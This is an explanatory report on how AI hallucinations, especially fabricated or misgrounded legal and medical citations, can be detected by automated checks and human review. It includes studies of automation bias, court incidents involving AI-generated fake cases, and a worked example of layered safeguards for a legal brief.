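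Comparing a model's answers to the same question can miss errors that the model repeats. If it picks a birthday at random, two attempts will agree about once in 365 times. If it has learned a popular misconception and gives it 95% of the time, two attempts will both contain it about 90% of the time and ten will all contain it about 60% of the time, so extra samples help little.

Grounding can make errors more consistent. If a legal research tool always retrieves only the overruled *Arturo D.* decision, its answers will all state the old rule and pass an agreement check. To catch the error, the software has to search differently or consult another source.

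### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers record the activity while the model answers thousands of questions with known answers. They then train the probe to distinguish the activity that accompanies right answers from the activity that accompanies wrong ones. A probe requires no extra answers, so it takes much less computation than sampling, but building one requires access to the model's internals, which a law firm using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

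The results so far are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' program was better than the models themselves at deciding which questions could be answered, but the activity Kumaran and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

A related method asks the model whether its proposed answer is true and reads the probabilities it gives to the tokens "True" and "False". Terven and colleagues measured how often this score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On the trivia questions, it did so 78% of the time, and their trained selector did so 85% of the time. These scores are useful for sorting answers, but many wrong answers still rank above right ones. A probe or score like this can also fail when the model has learned something false, since the model may process a false belief much as it does a true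 one.

### Reference checkers

A reference checker compares a citation with an outside record, so the model's confidence doesn't affect the result. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a checker for web links. It automates the test they used to count invented links, requesting each page and looking for missing ones in the Wayback Machine.

Three models used the checker to correct their own links while answering 435 questions. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ended with 7.5% broken links because it kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

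The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these in an ordinary browser, 89% led to a page that was live or merely blocked. A user who rejected every unclassified link would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten.

Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool for academic references that fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. The models first searched for a paper and wrote its entry, then corrected the entry against the record. The share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details changed from right to wrong. When the models searched and corrected in a single step, 4.8% of the details changed from right to wrong. Separating the steps probably made it harder for a model to mix its memory with the official record.

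No record of published papers is complete. The tool returned a valid entry for 84.4% of the paper versions the researchers looked up, but for only about half of those in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. A failed search is therefore a reason to look further, not proof that a citation is fabricated, as Xu and colleagues' audit of computer science papers also showed.

A checker that only confirms that a source exists will pass a misgrounded citation, such as *Lopez* cited for the rule it overruled, because the case is real. The broken links that Rao and colleagues removed may have been replaced by working links that don't support the text either, since their tool doesn't read the pages. To test support, software has to find the relevant passage and compare its meaning with the claim. Another language model usually does this.

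### Models as judges

Models also grade most large tests, because people can't read every answer. Kalai and colleagues note that these models make mistakes even in mathematics, where they sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct. Tests graded this way can therefore give credit for fluent errors that they should count as failures.

On short factual answers, a model can be a better judge than a fixed rule. Moon compared graders with human-reviewed labels on 240 replies. A mid-sized Qwen model matched 97.1% of the labels, while a program that looked for accepted wordings matched 83.8%. Two of the study's conclusions changed when the program did the grading. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found 40 were correct. They chose the sample to include particular kinds of cases, so 40 out of 62 isn't the general error rate of exact matching. They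 had earlier rejected a model as judge because it graded only 44 of 56 difficult cases correctly.

Even a good judge distorts a low error rate. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, and the judge misgrades 3% of both the right and the wrong answers. The judge will mark about 4.9% of answers wrong, and most of those will actually be correct. Two models with true error rates of 1% and 2% would then be hard to tell apart unless people reviewed the flagged answers.

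Judges may also favour models from their own family. To reduce this, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for its test of office work, AA-Briefcase. Only one judge decides each item, so using several evens out bias across the whole test but doesn't correct individual mistakes.

The judges in that test also see only the finished work, not the outside sources it cites, and their instructions are to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed in the submission". A report full of misgrounded citations could pass. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test from the company Harvey is stricter. It checks each document against the files supplied for the task, and a material hallucination reduces the score to zero, however good the rest of the work is.

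### Test questions and real work

Most of the figures above come from short questions with one accepted answer. SimpleQA, for example, includes a question about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A lawyer's question may have a false premise or several defensible answers, and the lawyer will often supply documents or let the model search. AA-Omniscience allows no searching, so a model's score is weak evidence of the errors it would make when working from good sources. The test also excludes easy questions, which make up much of what people ask.

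Another risk is that developers can train on public questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' results on public questions with their results on questions it keeps private. The average difference was only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that familiarity with the public questions has inflated scores on this test.

Detection methods may not transfer from one kind of question to another. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on one set of trivia questions and then applied it to questions that people had typed into Google. It gave about five right answers and four wrong ones per 100 questions, which under their scoring was worse than answering none. Moon found the same weakness in a confidence filter. When it was calibrated on a different set of questions, it did worse at a 75% threshold than always abstaining. Both methods failed when moved between sets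 of short factual questions in English, so a hospital has even less reason to expect a detector tested on trivia to perform as advertised on patient records.

A firm can get better evidence by testing a model on the firm's own past work, with the documents and search tools its staff would use. The test needs more cases than most firms would expect. If a firm found no serious errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, by the formula applied earlier to Pieces Technologies' claim.

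## Human review and its limits

A checking program can flag a doubtful answer, but a person still has to decide whether to use it. Courts, hospitals and journals count on that person to catch what the software missed. A reviewer can do this only under certain conditions, and if one is missing, the reviewer may approve a false statement in good faith.

| What the reviewer needs | What can happen without it |
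|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A man without a lawyer confirms that a case exists but can't tell that it helps his opponent |
| The sources | A doctor has to approve a transcript after the software has deleted the recording |
| Time | A lawyer gets a 40-page draft an hour before the deadline |
| Authority to reject | A junior consultant doubts a reference but can't hold back the report |
| A reason to doubt | A lawyer believes the software has already checked its citations |

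Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) argue in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people who don't subscribe to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage when they check citations. A free search will often show whether a case exists, but it may not show that a later court overruled it.

People often begin to doubt a model's output after a bad experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, the students described their own habits, and careful students may simply find more fabrications.

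The reviewer must also be likely to notice the model's errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that using AI as a second reader in medical diagnosis improves safety only if the doctor and the model err on different cases. If both mistake a rare disease for the common one it resembles, their agreement makes the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Reading an answer and opening its sources

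Many reviewers read an answer and check only whether it seems right. This can catch contradictions, such as the change of passenger halfway through the invented *Varghese* opinion, but it works poorly on most hallucinations because they read like true statements. Reviewers can instead open each source and compare it with the claim, which takes longer. In *Mata*, LoDuca read the filing for style and grammar, which could not have revealed that the cases were invented.

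Most people seem to check only whether a citation looks plausible. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT's users did so most often, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Participants were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Peer reviewers have little formal guidance on checking citations, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which helps explain why they miss so many false references.

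Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at everyday use. They took real conversations with chatbots and used a language model to classify how people responded to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. People questioned or disputed 28.7% of them. The answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. (Some of the saved conversations may have lost links that users saw.)

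The 28.7% doesn't measure how often people checked, because the logs don't record whether anyone opened a source or searched elsewhere. It also includes people who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, which sends the question back to the system that may have made the error. Schwartz did this in 2023 when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that it was.

Careful review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half for a doctor with 20 patients.

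### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing makes the first kind of error, and one who misses *Lopez* because the search tool did not return it makes the second.

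The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

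Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages probably understate the effect of the errors, since three of the six cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they scored about 28 points lower on the remaining three. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

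Experience helps reviewers, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
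|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

The form of a model's advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed real cases from scans and short descriptions. A model's standard output raised their accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but chance could explain either gain. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and the radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list.

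That result seems to conflict with other experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more, whether it was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* may reconcile these findings by proposing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan on the screen, but a lawyer who reads a model's explanation of what a court decided still has to open the decision to check it.

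### Law students working with AI

The main legal trial had more favourable results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments each to compare the retrieval tool Vincent AI with o1-preview and no AI. LawNext (2025) reports that the researchers found 3 hallucinations in all the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. Both numbers are low if each condition had a third of the work, or about 250 assignments.

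The counts cover finished work, so they measure the tool and the student together. They can't show how many false statements the students noticed and removed. The students might have been good reviewers, or the tools might have made few errors on these tasks.

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the researchers' advice that lawyers avoid using AI under "artificially tight time constraints" or when mentally tired.

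The published summaries discuss the quality of the memos and do not count invented citations. Late editing can introduce those too. *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that a lawyer in *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe* found real authorities on Westlaw, put them in a brief and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix the grammar and improve the wording. The brief ended up with false citations. Checking the citations before that edit would not have been enough.

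### Training, warnings and confidence labels

Training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from the flawed advice. It may still have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The evidence that general warnings work is weak. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, each student read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Some students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Those students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

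These students showed the opposite of automation bias, on average giving the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research. This may be because they had already committed to an answer, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's recommendation first. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who switched answers was not necessarily making a mistake, and the trial doesn't measure how well people detect errors.

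Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it. The difference makes sense because a warning that a legal tool often misses recent decisions tells a lawyer what to look up.

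Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most studies measure only whether people relied on the answer, so it is often unclear at which point a warning failed.

Confidence labels can mislead because people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Tentative phrasing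 may not help either. In *But it sounded confident*, people who read a chatbot's medical advice generally rated the chatbot as confident however it phrased the advice.

The best result for labels comes from the team that ran the trial in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report giving six cases to 72 doctors trained in AI. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

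Unlike an ordinary confidence label, the lights came from three models of different families, so they gave the doctor new evidence about a particular recommendation. The trial tested the lights together with the benchmark figure, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Warnings lose their value if too many are false. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test on excerpts from legal briefs, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the planted citation errors, but its combined score for precision and recall, 55.0%, implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who had checked several false alarms might start to ignore other warnings. *Who Does What?* describes research on this "alert fatigue" among doctors.

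Another approach, with mixed results, is to make people think about a problem before they see the machine's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing AI advice immediately with several ways of delaying it, and found that delay did not significantly improve performance overall. People who had to ask for the advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who decided without it did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right.

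Requiring reviewers to open every source gives them new evidence, not just more time as a delay does. Few experiments have tested this rule, so the case for it rests mainly on the kinds of error that reviewers can find only by checking the source.

### The State Farm filings

Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, a postal worker from Carson, California, is suing her insurer, State Farm, and others over repairs to her home after a fire in 2020. At a conference in Los Angeles Superior Court on 7 August 2026, her lawyers pointed out false citations and quotations in State Farm's motions. Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's outside lawyers, later confirmed that seven cases cited across eight filings did not exist. Some real cases were misnamed, and some quotations did not appear in the cases she had cited, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*.

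Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for legal work. She wrote that she had believed, wrongly, that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". Brinsa points out in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes a case search based on CourtListener, a free database, and a separate function for checking citations. The version Robinson used may have been different.

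The lead trial lawyer, Kenneth Katel of Musick, Peeler & Garrett, told the court, "I was not aware that AI had been used", and accepted full responsibility. State Farm said it expected its outside lawyers to confirm the accuracy of all their filings. Robinson relied on the software, Katel relied on Robinson, and State Farm relied on the firm. Each could reasonably expect someone else to have looked up the cited cases, but apparently nobody did until the filings reached the other side.

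Adding more reviewers to this chain would not have helped much, because the reviewers had no reason to doubt the citations. Katel didn't know AI was involved, and Robinson thought a trusted database had approved them. Her belief resembles that of the user who took high confidence to mean the system had verified its answer. Capriel (2026) reported in *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* that the firm had admitted the errors by 13 August. The firm also filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

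A similar misunderstanding arose in *Cassata*, a New York suit over a collapsed house. A junior lawyer apparently used AI to research and write an argument, did not check it, and denied having used AI. NYSBA reports that her supervisor believed the firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI.

A firm can guard against this by recording who opened each cited source. A blank entry then shows that nobody opened that source, which a signature at the end of the document would not show.

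### From experiments to daily work

None of the trials shows how often professionals catch hallucinations in their daily work. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases and the doctors in Pakistan in 3 of 6. A tool in daily use may be right for weeks before it makes a serious error. Its users might become less watchful in that time or learn its typical faults, and an afternoon's experiment can't show which.

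A wrong answer in a study does not harm a patient or lose a client's case, so people may check answers more carefully at work. But interruptions, deadlines and waiting patients may make them check less. The legal studies used students, who know less than practising lawyers, and most of the models tested have since been replaced by better ones.

Organisations could test how well their own reviewers catch errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured how far plausible errors planted in a chatbot's answers influenced people's finished work when they had a search engine beside the chatbot on the screen. A law firm could similarly put a few false citations into internal drafts, count how many its reviewers find, and remove the rest before filing. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into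 X-ray scans.

### Responsibility without the means to check

Regulators mostly assume that holding a person responsible is enough to guard against fabricated citations. California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed a similar duty for anyone who signs a filing, according to *Commit or Abstain?* The advantage of this approach is that a named person with a career to lose has a reason to check citations, and can search for a case without knowing how the model works.

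Critics object that human review can put the blame on someone who had little chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for every word they file, but also describes small firms with heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and too little support. She argues that companies selling legal AI must not let their marketing outweigh their disclaimers.

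*Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that official guidance in medicine consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where in the process it belongs or how to tell whether it works. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who leave more of the work to AI may gradually lose the skill they need to correct it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of diagnostic AI, but oversight by a pathologist who has lost that skill would be nominal.

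The objection is weak when the court case is invented. Overwork may explain why a lawyer skips the check, but Robinson could have searched for the seven names in a few minutes, and Katel could have asked for copies of the cases. Misgrounded citations are harder to catch, though a lawyer can still read the decision or leave out the citation.

The objection is much stronger when someone else controls the conditions for review. If a hospital gives a doctor two minutes to approve each note and lets the software delete the recording, the hospital has largely decided which errors will get through, even though only the doctor signs the note.

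## Combining the safeguards

Retrieval, automatic checks and human review each miss different errors, so an organisation can catch more hallucinations by using them together. The gain depends on how often one safeguard catches what the others miss.

### A workflow for a legal brief

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft a brief with 100 citations. It could combine the safeguards in seven steps.

| Step | What it can prevent or catch | What it can't catch |
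|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a model that makes few errors on the firm's own past work | Frequent guessing | A particular wrong answer |
| 2. Retrieve cases and statutes for the model to use | Many invented cases | A decisive case that the search missed |
| 3. Require a citation for every legal claim | Claims with no source | A citation that doesn't support its claim |
| 4. Look up each citation in a database | Cases that don't exist | Real cases cited for the wrong point |
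| 5. Have software compare each claim with the cited page | Many misgrounded claims and invented quotations | Subtle mismatches, and newer law that nobody retrieved |
| 6. Have a lawyer open every source | Misread cases and rulings that don't apply | Errors the lawyer lacks the time or knowledge to notice |
| 7. Record who checked each citation, and which tools they used | Skipped checks | A check that someone did badly |

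Step 4 comes before step 5 because a lookup takes seconds and needs no judgment. *GANDR* (2026), a system for producing legal answers, separates the two steps in the same way. A fixed rule tests whether each citation leads to a real source, and a language model then judges whether the source supports the claim. To test the model's judgments, two people with legal training labelled 148 claims. They agreed on 88.5% of them, so the human labels are uncertain for about one claim in nine.

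*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, distinguishes whether a report describes a source faithfully from whether the source supports the claim by applying to it. For example, a lawyer in a Texas court could describe California's *Lopez* decision accurately, but the decision would not bind that court.

Current models are much better at detecting a wrong case than a wrong passage. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations passages from court opinions and briefs, along with the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the claim. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic.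 Better retrieval would not have helped, because the models already had the page. But the errors were artificial, so models might catch a larger or smaller share of misgrounded citations in a real draft.

A firm also has to consider false alarms when it chooses a model for step 5. In the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. At these rates, a brief with 80 valid citations would get about 3 false alarms from Claude and 10 from GPT-5.4.

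Corrected citations need to go through the checks again. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. After the other side complained about fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

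### How many errors remain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10 of the draft's 100 citations are fabricated and another 10 are misgrounded. Each check misses some of these 20 errors.

| Check | Share of fabricated citations missed | Share of misgrounded citations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 10% | 100% |
| Software comparison with the source | 10% | 50% |
| Lawyer | 20% | 40% |

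If the checks fail independently, the firm can multiply these shares to find how many errors get past all three:

fabricated: 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

misgrounded: 10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2

If the three safeguards fail on the same citations, using all of them is no better than using the best one. In that case, one fabricated citation (10 × 0.1) and four misgrounded ones (10 × 0.4) remain.

In a common intermediate case, the lawyer sees a green tick beside a citation and doesn't open the source, and so misses any error the software missed.

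| Situation | Fabricated | Misgrounded | Total still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All three checks fail independently | 0.02 | 2 | About 2 |
| All three checks fail on the same citations | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The software checks fail independently, but the lawyer trusts every tick | 0.1 | 5 | About 5 |

For fabricated citations, the difference is between one in every 50 briefs and one in every brief. In all three situations with checks, most of the remaining errors are misgrounded citations, because the database lookup doesn't catch them. A firm with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it on checking whether cited sources support the claims.

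The general rule for two checks is

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

The software misses 50% of misgrounded citations. If the lawyer misses 40% of those, as expected if the lawyer's misses are independent of the software's, 20% of all misgrounded citations get through. If the lawyer misses 80% of them, 40% get through, the same as when the software also misses every error the lawyer misses. A firm can estimate the lawyer's miss rate on these citations by testing its reviewers on errors the software has already missed, but not by testing them on ordinary errors.

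### Why checks fail together

Checks often rely on the same source. If the firm's database lacks *Lopez*, for example, the model may cite the overruled *Arturo D.* decision. The lookup correctly confirms that the case exists, and the comparison software correctly finds the old rule on the cited page, but the brief still misstates current law.

Searching a different database helps, but it can also introduce errors. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes software that looked up academic references in two large catalogues. Its verdicts matched a manual check for only 75 of 100 references. The researchers chose the sample to include different kinds of verdict, so 75% is not the software's general accuracy. Even so, a firm should not treat such a tool's approval of a reference as final.

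Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. In a simulation of grading, a model used as a judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one itself.

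The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it measures which wrong answers the models chose, not how often both were wrong. But it suggests that using one leading model to write and another to check protects a firm less than it might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem with two different kinds of automated judge. They were wrong in many of the same places, so using one after the other improved the results only slightly.

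A check can also miss an error because an earlier step left it out. In GANDR, software divides each answer into separate claims before the audit. If the software omits a claim, neither the audit nor a lawyer who works only from the resulting list will examine it. The lawyer in step 6 should therefore start from the brief itself.

Colleagues can all miss the same errors if they don't know how a document was produced. In a 2026 case involving the law firm Pinsent Masons, a junior solicitor used AI for legal research and apparently did not tell the supervisors. The Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer using AI* reports that the firm gave the court references containing hallucinations, then used AI again to produce an equally flawed explanation. According to Legal Cheek, the tool had repeatedly warned the solicitor to check the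 material against authoritative sources. A record of which tools the solicitor had used would have given the supervisors a reason to check the work more closely.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Every added check takes time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that as AI makes legal work faster, lawyers must do correspondingly more to verify the output by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. He says they must check so thoroughly because AI tools cannot determine whether a statement is true and do not show how they reached it. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds that mistakes become more damaging to clients as lawyers trust AI more.

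A firm can test the claim on its own work with a simple formula:

break-even minutes per citation = (hours by hand − hours with AI) × 60 / number of citations

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 100-citation brief takes 40 hours by hand, including the time to read the cases, and 15 hours with AI before any checking. The firm breaks even if a lawyer takes 15 minutes to check each citation. It saves almost 17 hours if each check takes 5 minutes and loses more than 8 hours if each takes 20.

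The formula also shows a weakness in the paradox. Checking time depends on the number of citations and how hard each is to check, not on how fast the model wrote them. If a better model cut drafting from 15 hours to 5, checking the same 100 citations would take no longer, and the firm would save another 10 hours. Checking therefore limits the savings without necessarily cancelling them. Yuvaraj's conclusion would be more convincing if faster drafting led lawyers to file longer briefs with more citations, which seems possible.

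Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. It also argues that his argument relies too much on general chatbots, which lawyers should not use for legal research. A reader answered in the comments that many lawyers do use them, that it can take a long search to conclude that a case does not exist, and that lawyers must also look for what the AI left out.

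Existence checks largely remove the need to search for invented cases by hand, since software can flag them in seconds and a lawyer then has to confirm only those. Omissions are harder to deal with because a lawyer has to repeat some of the research to find them, which could take much longer than reading the cited cases.

Checking a random sample takes less time but can miss errors. If 5 of the 100 citations are wrong and a lawyer checks 20 at random, the lawyer has a 68% chance of finding at least one error, but on average finds only one of the five. Sampling can help a firm decide whether a tool is good enough to keep using, but it isn't enough for a court filing, since the judges in *Noland* expected the responsible lawyer to read every cited authority.

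A firm can also limit AI to tasks whose results are easy to verify. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. But some high-stakes results are quick to check. If software finds a termination clause in a 300-page contract, a lawyer can read the clause in a minute, however much money depends on it. Confirming that the contract has no such clause takes much longer.

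*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes how New Jersey's public defender office tried generative AI and found problems including hallucinations and a poor grasp of legal nuance. The researchers considered the failure rates unacceptable when a false citation could affect a criminal case. A search tool that only returns documents avoids the risk of invented cases if its collection is sound, but it saves less time because the lawyer still has to read the documents and write the argument.

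### Evidence from practice

There is little published field evidence that a complete workflow reduces errors. Most of the evidence covers only one or two steps. The automatic checker from Rao and colleagues, for example, tests only whether links work. The trial of 127 law students combined retrieval with human review and had encouraging results, but the students were working on set assignments, so the results may not carry over to a law firm with court deadlines.

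In the best-documented case from a large firm, the safeguards failed. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm also had a separate process for reviewing citations. In April 2026 it admitted to a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion contained AI hallucinations. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies and that the second review also missed the false citations.

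The firm made about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Some were apparently human, so the reviewers had missed ordinary mistakes as well as hallucinations.

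The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the hallucinations, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. An opponent is a good independent check because it has a motive to find mistakes and no reason to assume that someone else has already checked, but it finds them too late to prevent embarrassment. A firm could get some of the same benefit by asking a lawyer outside the team to try to disprove the citations before filing.

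One failure doesn't prove that layered checks are ineffective, because the public doesn't know how many other filings the same process had corrected. A firm could provide better evidence by counting the errors each step removes and then having outsiders audit a sample of finished filings. Butler Snow's review of its earlier filings shows that such an audit is practical.

### What published guidance asks for

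NIST and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, both cover much of this workflow, but from different directions. NIST's guidance is voluntary and applies to generative AI in any industry. It suggests that organisations:

- consider benchmark results when they choose a model to use with retrieval;
- test claims about a model's abilities with validated methods, and avoid generalising from anecdotes;
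- verify the sources and citations in its output, both before they deploy the system and while it is in use;
- evaluate its performance in real situations.

Solicitors who disregard the SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) risk disciplinary action. Under the notice, they should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Firms must also have effective systems, controls and supervision, but the SRA does not prescribe how they should check citations. According to New Law Journal, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

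A firm needs both NIST's advice, which is more useful for choosing and monitoring a system, and the SRA's, which is more useful for deciding whether a particular document is ready to file. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. It also warns of correlated failures when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. A firm faces a similar risk if its checks all depend on one model or database.

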